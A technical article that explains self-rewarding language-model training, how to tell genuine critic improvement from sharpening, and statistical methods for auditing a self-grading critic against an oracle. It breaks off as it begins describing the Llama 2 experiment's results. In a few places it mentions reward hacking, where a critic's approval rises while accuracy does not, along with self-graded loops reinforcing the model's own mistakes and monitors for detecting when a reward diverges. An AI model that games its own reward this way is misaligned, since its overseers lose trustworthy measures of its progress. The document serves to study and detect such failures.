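# Do self-rewarding language models bootstrap? Measuring a model's critic against an outside oracle during training

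## What a self-rewarding loop is and what would count as bootstrapping

A self-rewarding language model learns from the grades it gives its own answers. In each round, it writes several answers to a prompt and scores them, and training then adjusts its weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model writes and scores the answers in the next round. Yuan, Pang and colleagues named the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024).

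In a self-rewarding loop, the same model weights usually serve as both the policy, which writes answers, and the critic, which grades them. The critic is also called the "judge" or "self-reward", and in some variants it is a separate network. To find out whether the grades are any good, researchers need an oracle, which is an outside standard such as an answer key, a set of unit tests or human rankings. Training on its own grades might make the model better at grading as well as answering, so that each round would provide better grades for the next. Or the critic might not improve, and the policy would then improve only as far as the critic can tell good answers from bad.

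### One round, step by step

Yuan and colleagues' slides for the ICML 2024 machine-learning conference use the example prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old". The model samples four answers. Answer A starts with gravity, B with war, C with the Moon as a natural satellite, and D with people who went to the Moon. In the ordinary pipeline, human annotators rank the four answers, with D first.

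In the self-rewarding loop, the same model receives a second prompt containing the question, one of the answers and a marking scheme, and writes a short justification followed by a score from 0 to 5. Yuan and colleagues used a scheme that adds one point for relevance, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, and so on up to a fifth for an expert answer without padding. Because scores vary from one sample to the next, they averaged three for each answer.

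Suppose the average scores are 2.7 for A, 1.3 for B, 3.0 for C and 4.3 for D. The loop keeps the highest-scoring answer, D, and the lowest, B, and drops the other two. Together with the prompt, D and B form a preference pair, with D as the preferred answer and B as the rejected one. If the top and bottom scores had tied, the loop would have discarded the prompt. The loop collects a few thousand preference pairs into a training set without a human reading any of the answers. Training on this set produces a new model, which repeats the process on new prompts.

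Before any self-graded round, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned their model on human-written answers and on sample gradings that agreed with human rankings. The result is the seed model, and the loop starts with whatever it learned from people.

### How the preference pairs change the model

The older way to train on preferences uses a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers fit it to human comparisons so that the preferred answer of each pair gets the higher number, freeze it, and then use reinforcement learning to push the policy towards high-reward answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate network. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on the pairs by minimizing this loss, averaged over all pairs:

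$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The ratio $\rho(y)$ compares an answer's probability under the model being trained, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, with its probability under a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The reference model is usually a frozen copy from before this training. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely training keeps the model to the reference.

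At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of D relative to the reference and halves that of B, with $\beta = 0.1$ (the value Yuan and colleagues used), the number inside the brackets rises to 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. The update thus makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, while the reference keeps the model from drifting too far.

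The critic affects the loss only by choosing which answer is $y_w$, and the loss does not depend on whether that choice is right. Rafailov and colleagues also show that a pair changes the weights more when the model currently ranks the two answers against the label. This is efficient when the labels are good, but it also means that a wrong label changes the weights most when the policy had ranked the answers correctly. In a self-rewarding loop, the policy damaged by that update is also the next critic.

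### Why people want such a loop

Human comparisons cost money. Yuan and colleagues argue that training on them is also limited by the amount and quality of the data, and perhaps by human ability itself. They add that a frozen reward model cannot improve as the policy improves. In their conference slides, they say that people find answers harder to judge as the answers get longer and need more expertise.

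A critic that improves along with the policy would remove the cap. In 2024 Yuan and colleagues called this "a kind of virtuous circle", but added that the improvement probably saturates in realistic settings. The *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025), an industry paper on a recommendation system, describes a similar "flywheel effect" in which better outputs give the evaluator richer training signals and the better evaluator then improves the outputs, without recurring annotation costs.

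### Bootstrapping and sharpening

A self-rewarding loop bootstraps if a better policy yields a better critic, and the better critic yields further gains in the policy, without new outside supervision. Improving the policy might improve the critic because grading an answer against a marking scheme is itself a matter of following instructions. Yuan and colleagues offer this explanation for a modest rise in their critic's agreement with human rankings. However, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, point out that when writer and grader share weights, their errors correlate, so the loop may most strongly reward the mistakes the model is most confident about.

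Much of what looks like bootstrapping could be something more modest. By an argument from information theory, training a model on its own output cannot create information that the model did not already contain. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from this point and ask why self-training helps at all. Their answer is that models are often better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one. A model may therefore hold good answers that it rarely gives, and self-training can move those answers into its default behaviour. They call this sharpening and define the sharpened model as one that approximately returns

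$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y} \; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x; \pi_{\text{base}})$$

that is, for each prompt, the answer with the highest self-assigned reward $r_{\text{self}}$. The important symbol is $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The reward comes from the model as it stood before training, so the target never moves.

The moon-landing prompt shows how large the effect can be. If the seed model writes an answer as good as D one time in four, and its critic always recognizes such an answer, then keeping the answer the critic rates highest out of four samples gives a good one 68% of the time. With sixteen samples, this rises to 99%. Training the model until it gives those best-of-sixteen answers on the first try would raise its single-answer success rate from 25% to 99% with no outside labels, even though the seed model could already write every one of those answers.

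This is useful because it avoids sampling sixteen answers every time. But it is limited to the best answer that the original critic can pick from what the original policy can produce. Bootstrapping would require the critic to improve, so that the loop could exceed that limit.

### Five tests

The following working criteria separate the two. They are a yardstick for comparing experiments and not an established standard in the field.

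1. The policy improves on an outside measure, with no new outside labels.
2. The critic improves when researchers check it against an oracle.
3. A run that uses the updated critic beats an otherwise equal run in which the first-round critic stays frozen.
4. The gain exceeds what the seed model reaches by sampling more answers and choosing among them with its own critic.
5. The gains continue over several rounds.

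In the first test, an "outside measure" is one that the loop never optimizes. A rise in the critic's own scores does not count, because training on those scores raises them whether or not the answers improve. An outside measure can still mislead if it has a known weakness. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the average answer more than doubled in length between the seed model and the last model, and GPT-4, a different language model, did much of the final grading. They acknowledge that estimated quality tends to rise with length, so some of the measured gain may be wordiness. Grading mathematics problems against an answer key avoids this, and comparing answers of equal length partly avoids it.

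"No new outside labels" is also harder to satisfy than it sounds, because outside supervision can enter indirectly. Yuan and colleagues generated the new prompts with a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose training used over a million human annotations. They also used Anthropic's Claude 2 to compare successive checkpoints and decide when to stop training. Neither step labels a training pair, but the choice of checkpoint in particular lets an outside judgement of quality influence the result. If researchers stop training whenever an outside grader detects a decline, their reported results will tend not to show one.

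A loop can pass the first test without having bootstrapped anything. Suppose a critic picks the better answer in 75 pairs out of 100 and never improves. DPO on its labels will still, on the whole, make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The policy improves on the outside measure without anyone supplying new labels, and progress stops once the critic cannot detect the remaining differences between the policy's answers. This is ordinary preference training with an automated grader. The self-grading may not matter. In an ablation in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), replacing the model's own grades with those of a separate judge model, AutoJ-6B, left overall performance about the same.

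Checking the critic against an oracle detects cases where the policy changes but the critic stays the same or gets worse. This is the most direct of the five tests, but a critic can pass it with a very small improvement. Going from 75 to 76 correct pairs would count, though it may be too little to change what the policy learns.

The frozen-critic comparison uses two runs that start from the same seed model and have the same prompts, number of pairs and training steps. The only difference is that the current model grades the responses in one run and the first-round model grades them in the other. Any benefit from preference training itself appears in both runs, so the remaining difference in results comes from updating the critic.

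Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, ran a small version of this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their critic wrote down what an answer lacked, and the score was the similarity between the answer and this criticism, measured with a text-embedding model. GPT-4o mini then compared each trained model with the original on 1,000 prompts. The model trained with a frozen critic won 52.0% of comparisons, the one with a moving critic 51.3%, and the one with random grades 49.9%. None of these differences is statistically significant, since the standard error on each rate is about 1.6 points. Stranges and Yang hypothesize that a moving critic may destabilize training because the standard shifts as the policy learns. I would not read much into the ordering, since neither critic produced a clear gain over random grading.

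*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer difference. In this system, a Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them, and a Judge, which is trained further in every round, scores the answers. When the Judge was frozen, the Solver kept pace with the full system for three rounds and then levelled off. It finished 1.66 points below the full system on benchmarks with checkable answers and 4.44 points below it on open-ended ones. Updating the critic can therefore improve the Solver, especially on tasks with no answer key.

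J-Zero, however, is not a pure case of a model grading itself. The Judge is a separate, ready-made reward model that has already had preference training, and it does not learn from its own scores. Chu and colleagues train it on pairs of answers whose order they assume from how each answer was produced: the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one the Solver writes in a single attempt. When they had Claude Opus 4.8 check the second kind of pair, the supposedly better answer won only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round, but roughly 70 to 80% in later rounds. A better Solver therefore did produce better training pairs for the Judge, which is one part of the loop, but the designers supplied the rule for ordering those pairs.

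The fourth test addresses sharpening. Its baseline is best-of-N sampling, in which the seed model generates N answers and its own critic chooses one, with no training. Huang and colleagues tried this with N = 50 on seven models and six tasks, scoring each answer only by the probability the model assigned to it. The chosen answers were often better than the model's ordinary output.

The right N for a best-of-N baseline depends on how many rounds the loop has run. An idealized loop might keep the critic frozen and, in each round, train the policy to reproduce its own best-of-four answers exactly. After one round, a single answer would be as good as the best of four from the seed model. The second round would select the best of four such answers, equivalent to the best of 16 from the seed model, and the third round would bring this to 64. Real training is messier, but beating best-of-four sampling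 after three rounds is still very weak evidence of bootstrapping.

The same arithmetic limits what the fifth test can establish. Continued gains rule out a one-off benefit, such as a model learning the expected format when it first receives preference training. The original experiment provides little evidence of continued gains, because only two of its three models were trained in self-graded rounds. Chu and colleagues, who also chose their stopping point by benchmark score, report gains through ten rounds, whereas two rival methods peaked at the second. But ten rounds of the idealized loop, with a critic that never improves, correspond to picking the best of about a million samples. Gains over many rounds are therefore evidence of bootstrapping only if the frozen-critic run has already fallen behind.

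## How to measure agreement between critic and oracle

Researchers test whether a critic improves during a self-rewarding loop by saving the model after each round, having each saved version grade a set of answers, and comparing its verdicts with an oracle's. But several common measures of agreement can rise as the policy improves even if the critic has not changed.

### Accept-or-reject verdicts

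In the simplest case, the critic accepts or rejects each answer and the oracle marks it right or wrong. Raw agreement is the share of answers that are either right and accepted or wrong and rejected. It depends heavily on how many of the answers are right.

Suppose a critic accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and these rates never change. At the start, the policy answers 30% of problems correctly, so critic and oracle agree on 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 69% of answers. Some rounds later, the policy answers 70% correctly, and agreement is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81%. Agreement has risen 12 points without any improvement in the critic, because the critic judges right answers more accurately than wrong ones and the policy now produces more right answers.

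Cohen's kappa is the usual correction for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the critic's and oracle's verdicts were unrelated but kept their overall acceptance rates. At the start, the critic accepts 55% of all answers and the oracle 30%, so $p_e$ is 0.55 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.70 = 48%, and kappa is 0.40. When the policy improves enough that the oracle accepts 70% of its answers, kappa is 0.53. At 90%, kappa drops back to 0.41 while raw agreement climbs to 87%. Kappa therefore also changes with the policy, and not in a consistent direction.

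Discrimination avoids this problem. It is the true-positive rate (the share of right answers that the critic accepts) minus the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). Each rate is calculated from only one kind of answer, so the mix of right and wrong answers doesn't affect the result. For this critic, discrimination is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 throughout.

| Same critic, policy accuracy of: | 30% | 70% | 90% |
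|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 69% | 81% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right (precision) | 49% | 84% | 95% |
| Judge–truth gap, in points | +25 | +5 | −5 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the same quantity, under its older name of Youden's J, for choosing between automated judges. If a share $x$ of the answers is right, the critic accepts a share $y = \text{TPR} \cdot x + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - x)$, where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. A change in true accuracy therefore appears in the critic's acceptance rate as

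$$\Delta y = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \cdot \Delta x$$

In the example, accuracy rises by 40 points and the acceptance rate rises by 20, from 55% to 75%. If the critic had zero discrimination, its acceptance rate would not change.

One of their test cases shows how raw agreement can mislead. Two judges looked for rule violations in 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses, while Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B had higher raw agreement, 90% to 85%, because most of the responses were not violations, but A had higher discrimination, 0.61 to 0.49.

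However, Collot and colleagues want a judge for comparing models, and two critics with the same discrimination can have very different effects when a loop trains on accepted answers. A critic that accepts 50% of right answers and no wrong ones has a discrimination of 0.50, as does one that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the policy is right only 10% of the time, everything the first critic accepts is right, but only 20% of what the second accepts is. Researchers should therefore report both rates alongside their difference. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, matters for the same reason, although it also depends on how often the policy is right. The equivalent measure is pseudo-label accuracy in loops where the model picks one answer per problem, often its majority answer, and treats it as correct.

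The judge–truth gap is the share of answers the critic accepts minus the share that are right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, who used it to audit a self-judging model with a hidden answer key, splits it into two parts:

$$\text{gap} = (1 - a) \cdot \text{FPR} - a \cdot (1 - \text{TPR})$$

where $a$ is the policy's accuracy. The first part counts wrong answers accepted and the second right answers rejected. The gap is useful for detecting reward hacking, because it grows when the critic's approval rises and accuracy does not. But it is a poor measure of the critic's skill, since the two kinds of error can cancel. A critic that accepts 30% of answers at random has a gap of zero when the policy is right 30% of the time, and it cannot tell right from wrong at all.

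### Comparisons and scores

Many self-rewarding loops train on pairs of answers, so it makes sense to check the critic on pairs too. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which critic and oracle prefer the same answer. Collot and colleagues point out that plain accuracy works well here because every pair has one winner and one loser. But if the policy's answers to a prompt become more similar in quality, the pairs get harder and pairwise accuracy falls without any change in the critic.

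Pairwise accuracy needs an explicit rule for ties. If the 90%/40% critic judges one right and one wrong answer independently, it favours the right answer 54% of the time, favours the wrong one 4% of the time, and gives both the same verdict 42% of the time. Its pairwise accuracy is 75% if ties count as half and 93% if they are dropped. The 93% is the accuracy of the labels in a loop that discards ties, while the 75% measures how well the critic separates right from wrong answers across all pairs. A critic that starts to use finer scores will tie less often, so its accuracy on untied pairs could fall even as it supplies more usable pairs.

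Measured agreement also depends on the grading format. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey *LLMs-as-Judges* that a model may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet not prefer the first when it compares them directly. It can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. An audit should therefore use the same prompt and scoring rule as the training loop, because good results in a different format may not carry over.

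When the critic and the oracle both rank several answers, researchers often report a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. In the moon-landing example, the critic ranked the four answers D, C, A, B. If people ranked them D, A, C, B, the two rankings would agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one. Kendall's tau, which is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, would be (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's correlation, which is based on the distance between each answer's two ranks, would be 0.80.

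Neither number shows where in the ranking the critic and people disagree. If people had ranked the answers C, D, A, B, both correlations would be the same. But the loop uses only the critic's top and bottom answers, so it trains towards D in both cases, which is correct under the first human ranking but not under the second, where people preferred C. Correlations also tend to be smaller when all the answers are of similar quality. They don't change if the critic adds a point to every score, so they can't detect uniform inflation.

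For critics that give numerical scores, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Scoring at random gives an expected AUC of 0.5, and a critic that ranks every right answer above every wrong one has an AUC of 1. If the critic only accepts or rejects, AUC equals (1 + discrimination)/2, which is 0.75 for the critic above.

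Pooling answers to different problems can inflate AUC. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a network to predict whether a mathematics solution would be correct, using labels from an answer checker. After only 256 tokens of a solution (a token is a word or part of a word), the network's pooled AUC was 0.958, but its AUC among attempts at the same problem was 0.526, which is close to chance. The network had recognized which problems were hard but could not yet tell good attempts from bad ones. The within-problem AUC is therefore the relevant measure for a training loop that compares answers to the same prompt.

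AUC also ignores the cut-off for acceptance. Between training steps 200 and 300, the network's pooled AUC rose slightly, from 0.923 to 0.930, but its scores shifted so much that precision at one fixed cut-off fell from 0.80 to 0.54. A loop that accepted answers above that cut-off would have received much worse labels, even though the critic had become slightly better at ranking.

### Fixed answers, fresh answers and the checkpoint grid

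Even a good measure can mislead if the answers change along with the critic. One solution is to collect a fixed test set once and have every checkpoint grade it. Because the answers stay the same, any difference beyond noise comes from the critic. The set needs plenty of right and wrong answers, and Collot and colleagues recommend drawing them from several models so that one model's quirks do not dominate.

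But a fixed set can become outdated as the policy starts to make different mistakes. *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports this in VeriFine, a system that trains driving and robot-navigation models with an automated critic. The first-round critic's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on driving cases from the original policy, but only 0.07 on difficult cases from a later policy. Testing on the original cases alone would not have revealed this drop. After the critic was revised with human help, the correlation on the later cases rose to 0.74. The drop probably overstates how quickly an ordinary critic goes out of date, because the researchers selected later cases on which the critic and humans disagreed or the critic was near its limits.

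The alternative is to grade fresh answers from the current policy. This measures the quality of the labels used in training, but if agreement falls, the critic may have got worse or the answers may have become harder to judge.

Researchers can separate the two by saving the answers from every round and having every critic checkpoint grade all of them. This also works when the same weights serve as both policy and critic, since any checkpoint can grade answers that another checkpoint generated. The grid below uses invented numbers to show discrimination for three critics and three sets of answers.

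| | Answers from round 0 | Answers from round 1 | Answers from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic from round 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Critic from round 1 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Critic from round 2 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The diagonal, where each critic grades answers from its own round, goes 0.50, 0.47, 0.46. On its own, this looks like a critic in slow decline. But every column rises from top to bottom, so on any given set of answers the later critics are better. Every row falls from left to right, so the later answers are harder to judge. Writing $D_{i,j}$ for the discrimination of critic $i$ on answers from round $j$, the change along the diagonal splits exactly:

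$$D_{2,2} - D_{0,0} = \underbrace{(D_{2,2} - D_{0,2})}_{\text{critic: } +0.11} + \underbrace{(D_{0,2} - D_{0,0})}_{\text{answers: } -0.15} = -0.04$$

The split depends on which answers serve as the reference. With round-0 answers, the critic's gain is 0.07 and the effect of the answers is −0.11. In this grid, the critic improved most on the new answers, which are the ones that matter for further training. Gains on old answers but none on new ones would be a bad sign for bootstrapping.

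A fall in agreement along a row has at least two possible causes. A better policy may leave only subtle mistakes, which any critic would find harder to detect. Or training may have favoured mistakes that this critic accepts. Grading the same answers with an unrelated critic helps to tell these apart. If only the loop's own critic does worse, the second cause is more likely. If both do worse, either cause remains possible, because two critics can share a weakness.

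Li and colleagues built a grid of this kind with their mathematics network. Ten policy checkpoints each wrote 32 solutions to each of the same 512 problems, and nine critic checkpoints each scored all ten sets of 16,384 solutions, for about 1.5 million scores. Averaged over the ten policies, within-problem AUC rose from 0.765 for the earliest critic to 0.842 for the latest. The 95% interval for a single cell was roughly ±0.02, so the rise is much larger than the noise. Because this critic learned from an answer checker's labels, the result demonstrates the method but is not evidence about self-rewarding loops.

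A smaller comparison from the same work shows how the diagonal can overstate a critic's improvement. An early critic had an AUC of 0.91 on solutions from an early policy, and a late critic had 0.96 on solutions from a late policy. The late critic scored 0.94 on the early solutions, so about 0.03 of the 0.05 gain came from the better critic and 0.02 from solutions that had become easier to judge.

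### How many answers it takes

Real changes in a critic may be only a few points, and small test sets cannot detect them. Suppose a critic agrees with the oracle on 80% of answers in one round and 83% in a later one, on two separate samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each sample needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.83 \times 0.17)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}600$$

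answers. With a few hundred answers per round, a three-point rise and no change look much the same.

A paired test, in which both critics grade the same answers, needs fewer. Most answers are easy or hard for both critics and tell us little about the difference. What counts is how often one critic is right and the other wrong. If the later critic corrects 6% of the earlier one's verdicts and spoils 3%, about 780 answers are enough. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for paired comparisons:

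$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2 / K_A + \sigma_B^2 / K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect, and the two $z$ values are the 1.96 and 0.84 used above. $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between critics A and B varies from item to item. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each critic's result on one item varies when it grades the item again, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of gradings averaged. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of three points with no variation between repeats requires 969 items.

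Grading each item several times can help a lot when a critic is inconsistent. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 items, going from one sample per item to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the model's sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) to get consistent verdicts with fewer gradings, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variation between items.

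These calculations assume independent items, but several answers to the same prompt are not independent. For a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. For groups of equal size, the effective number of independent answers is roughly the total number divided by $1 + (m - 1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on the same prompt. With eight answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.1, so matching 2,600 independent answers would take about 8,100 answers to roughly 1,000 prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, and handles the dependence by resampling whole questions with all their variants.

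The precision of a discrimination estimate is limited by the number of answers of the rarer kind. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the standard error for the 90%/40% critic is about 0.026. With 900 right and 100 wrong, it is 0.05, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.10. Wrong answers become rarer as a policy improves, so the critic gets harder to measure when its progress is most interesting. Sampling more answers to prompts that the policy still gets wrong would help.

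A large grid also makes false discoveries more likely. A grid of five critics by five sets of answers has 25 cells, which makes 300 pairs to compare. At the 5% level, about 15 of these comparisons would appear significant even if nothing had changed. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for this across all the comparisons. Choosing one main comparison before training is simpler and preserves more statistical power.

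None of this accounts for randomness in training. A second run from the same seed model, with different random numbers, can produce a different critic, and a larger test set only measures the first critic more precisely. If the results of three runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for the average is about ±5 points. A three-point improvement in one run is therefore weak evidence about the method.

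### When is a critic "flat"?

An estimate of the slope (the average change per round) with its confidence interval is a better way to judge whether a critic is flat than a significance test. Researchers sometimes call a critic flat because they found no significant change, but a small study will often find none even when the critic did change.

Suppose five checkpoints, from round 0 to round 4, each grade a separate sample of 400 answers and agree with the oracle about 80% of the time. Each agreement rate has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so the slope of a line fitted to all five has a standard error of 2/√10, or 0.63 points per round. If the estimated slope were zero, its 95% interval would be about ±1.2 points per round, which is compatible with a change of up to 5 points in either direction over the four rounds. With 1,600 answers per checkpoint, the range over four rounds is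 still ±2.5 points.

To claim that a critic is flat, researchers therefore need to define how small a change is too small to matter, and they should do so before they see the results. If the limit is half a point per round, they can call the critic flat only when the whole interval lies between −0.5 and +0.5. In the example, even 1,600 answers per checkpoint would not be enough, so researchers should report the result as "undetermined". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence limits of this kind and a null test that compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Any "change" in the null test comes from a fault in the measurement. Li and colleagues likewise tested the slope of their frozen critic's AUC instead of only comparing its highest and lowest readings.

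### When the oracle is wrong

Oracles also make errors, which this section has ignored so far. Answer keys contain mistakes, unit tests miss bugs and people disagree with each other. On yes-or-no verdicts, a critic and an oracle agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the critic is right 80% of the time, the oracle is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. A perfect critic would agree with this oracle only 90% of the time. Improvements also look smaller than they are, because a 5-point rise in the critic's accuracy would raise agreement by only 4 points.

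This kind of error makes the critic look worse than it is, but shared errors make it look better. If the same critic is wrong on every answer that the oracle gets wrong, the two agree on 90% of answers, 16 points more than before, even though neither's accuracy has changed. Over several rounds, agreement could rise simply because the critic picks up the oracle's mistakes. This is a particular risk when the oracle is another language model, since the two may have learned from similar text or from each other's output.

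Rechecking the oracle's labels only where the critic disagrees can raise measured agreement but never lower it, because it corrects the oracle's errors where the critic was right and misses the errors they share. An unbiased check uses a random sample of all cases, including those where the two agree.

The critic can also influence human scorers. In VeriFine, human experts helped revise the critic's marking scheme by discussing difficult cases with an automated agent, and they sometimes changed their scores after reading the critic's explanations. Agreement on those cases would be weak evidence that the critic is accurate. For the final test, Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a separate group of annotators, who scored the cases without seeing the critic's scores, and then froze the labels.

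### Calling in human labels

An audit can also run during training, as an alarm. VeriFine has a rule for deciding when its critic needs human help. Alongside the critic that provides the reward, a second, fixed evaluator scores the policy on a fixed set of 2,134 driving scenes by comparing its reasoning with reference explanations checked by experts. Let $P_t$ be the policy's average score from the fixed evaluator at check $t$, and $\Delta P_t = P_t - P_{t-1}$ its change since the last check. Let $\Delta R_t$ be the corresponding change in the score from the critic. The rule of Zhou and colleagues uses two quantities:

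$$S_t = \frac{P_t - P_{t-K}}{K}, \qquad G_t = |\Delta R_t - \Delta P_t|$$

The first quantity is the average improvement over the last $K$ checks, and a small value means that progress has stalled. The second is the mismatch between the two changes, and a large value means that the critic's reward no longer follows the policy's performance. The system checks every 150 training steps, with $K = 4$ and a threshold of 0.5. Zhou and colleagues do not specify how the two quantities are combined.

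When the rule fires, the system collects cases from the latest policy on which the critic is uncertain or inconsistent, or where an error would matter most. People score these cases, and the agent revises the marking scheme. It keeps a revision only if agreement with people improves on the new cases without getting much worse on the old ones. Over three rounds, the fixed evaluator's score for the policy rose from 60.56 to 71.61 out of 100. This is not bootstrapping, because people added new labels between rounds, but the same two quantities could monitor a fully closed loop without feeding anything back into it.

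One weakness of the rule for that purpose is that the mismatch $G_t$ covers a single interval, which makes it much noisier than $S_t$. The first quantity, $S_t$, smooths out much of the noise by comparing the current policy with the policy 600 steps earlier. If scores for individual scenes have a standard deviation of 30 points and a correlation of 0.7 between checks, $\Delta P_t$ alone has a standard error of about 0.5 points, as large as the threshold.

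$G_t$ can also fail to detect slow divergence. If the critic's reward rises 0.4 points more than performance at every check, $G_t$ never reaches 0.5, yet after ten checks the two are 4 points further apart. Comparing both scores with their values at the start of training would reveal this. Taking the absolute value also hides which score rose faster. By the formula from Collot and colleagues, an imperfect accept-or-reject critic with constant error rates should show a smaller change than the true one. A reward that rises more slowly than performance is therefore normal, while one that rises faster means the critic's error rates have changed.

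The fixed evaluator is itself a model, and its scores correlate with human scores at 0.82. It learned from labels from Claude Opus and two other model families, and the reward critic learned from Claude Opus 5 with a closely related marking scheme. Mistakes shared by the evaluator and the critic would raise $R$ and $P$ together and leave $G_t$ near zero. An answer key or fresh human scores would be a safer reference.

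### A protocol

1. Before training, choose the measure, the main comparison and the smallest change that would matter. A good main comparison is the last critic against the seed critic, both grading answers from the last round.
2. Choose an oracle and estimate its error rate on a random sample. Keep its verdicts out of the critic's prompts, the training data and the choice of checkpoints.
3. Run a small pilot to see how often two critics differ and how strongly results cluster by prompt, and calculate the number of prompts from that.
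4. Save the model after every round. Have each version write several answers to the same held-out prompts, with the same sampling settings.
5. Add a fixed set of answers from other models, with plenty of right and wrong ones.
6. Have every saved critic grade every set of answers, using the prompt and scoring rule from training. Have one critic grade everything twice, as a null test.
7. For each cell of the grid, report the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate and discrimination. If training uses pairs or scores, add pairwise accuracy with a stated rule for ties, or within-prompt AUC. Report the policy's accuracy and the judge–truth gap next to them.
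8. Read down the columns for changes in the critic, along the rows for changes in the answers, and along the diagonal for the quality of the labels that training received.
9. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts, and fit a slope across rounds. Call the critic flat only if the whole interval lies within the limits from step 1, and call the result undetermined if the interval includes both zero and changes that would matter.
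10. Repeat the training with at least three random seeds, and base any claim about the method on the variation between runs.

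## The first self-rewarding experiment, on Llama 2 70B

In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues reported that a self-rewarding loop had improved both the answers of Meta's Llama 2 70B and its ability to grade answers. They compared the model's grading with human rankings after every round, and agreement rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over two self-graded rounds.

### Building the seed model

The human data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote several answers to the same prompt and ranked them. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model on 3,200 of these prompts, each paired with its top-ranked answer. The resulting baseline could follow instructions but had not been trained to grade answers.

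Open Assistant contains rankings but no scores or written justifications, so the baseline had to produce those itself. It graded the human-written answers with the five-point marking scheme, and Yuan and colleagues kept a grading only if the order of its scores matched the human ranking. Because the baseline gave a 4 most often, they also threw out some of the gradings with that score. This left 1,630 grading examples for training and 541 for evaluation. The selection of these examples depended on human judgement, even though the baseline wrote them. The seed model is Llama 2 70B fine-tuned on the 3,200 answers and the 1,630 gradings together.

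The loop works much worse without the grading examples. In an ablation, Yuan and colleagues started it from the baseline, which often ignored the required format and otherwise tended to give everything a 4. Since the loop discards ties, it collected only 541 preference pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main run. The policy still improved on the baseline but lagged far behind the main run, and the gap widened in the second round.

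The wording of the marking scheme also affected the baseline's pairwise accuracy, which was 26.6% with a multiple-choice version of the five-point scale and 65.1% with the additive version. Yuan and colleagues made this comparison on the same human-ranked evaluation set that they later used to track the critic, so the oracle influenced the critic's design before the loop began.

### What happened to the policy

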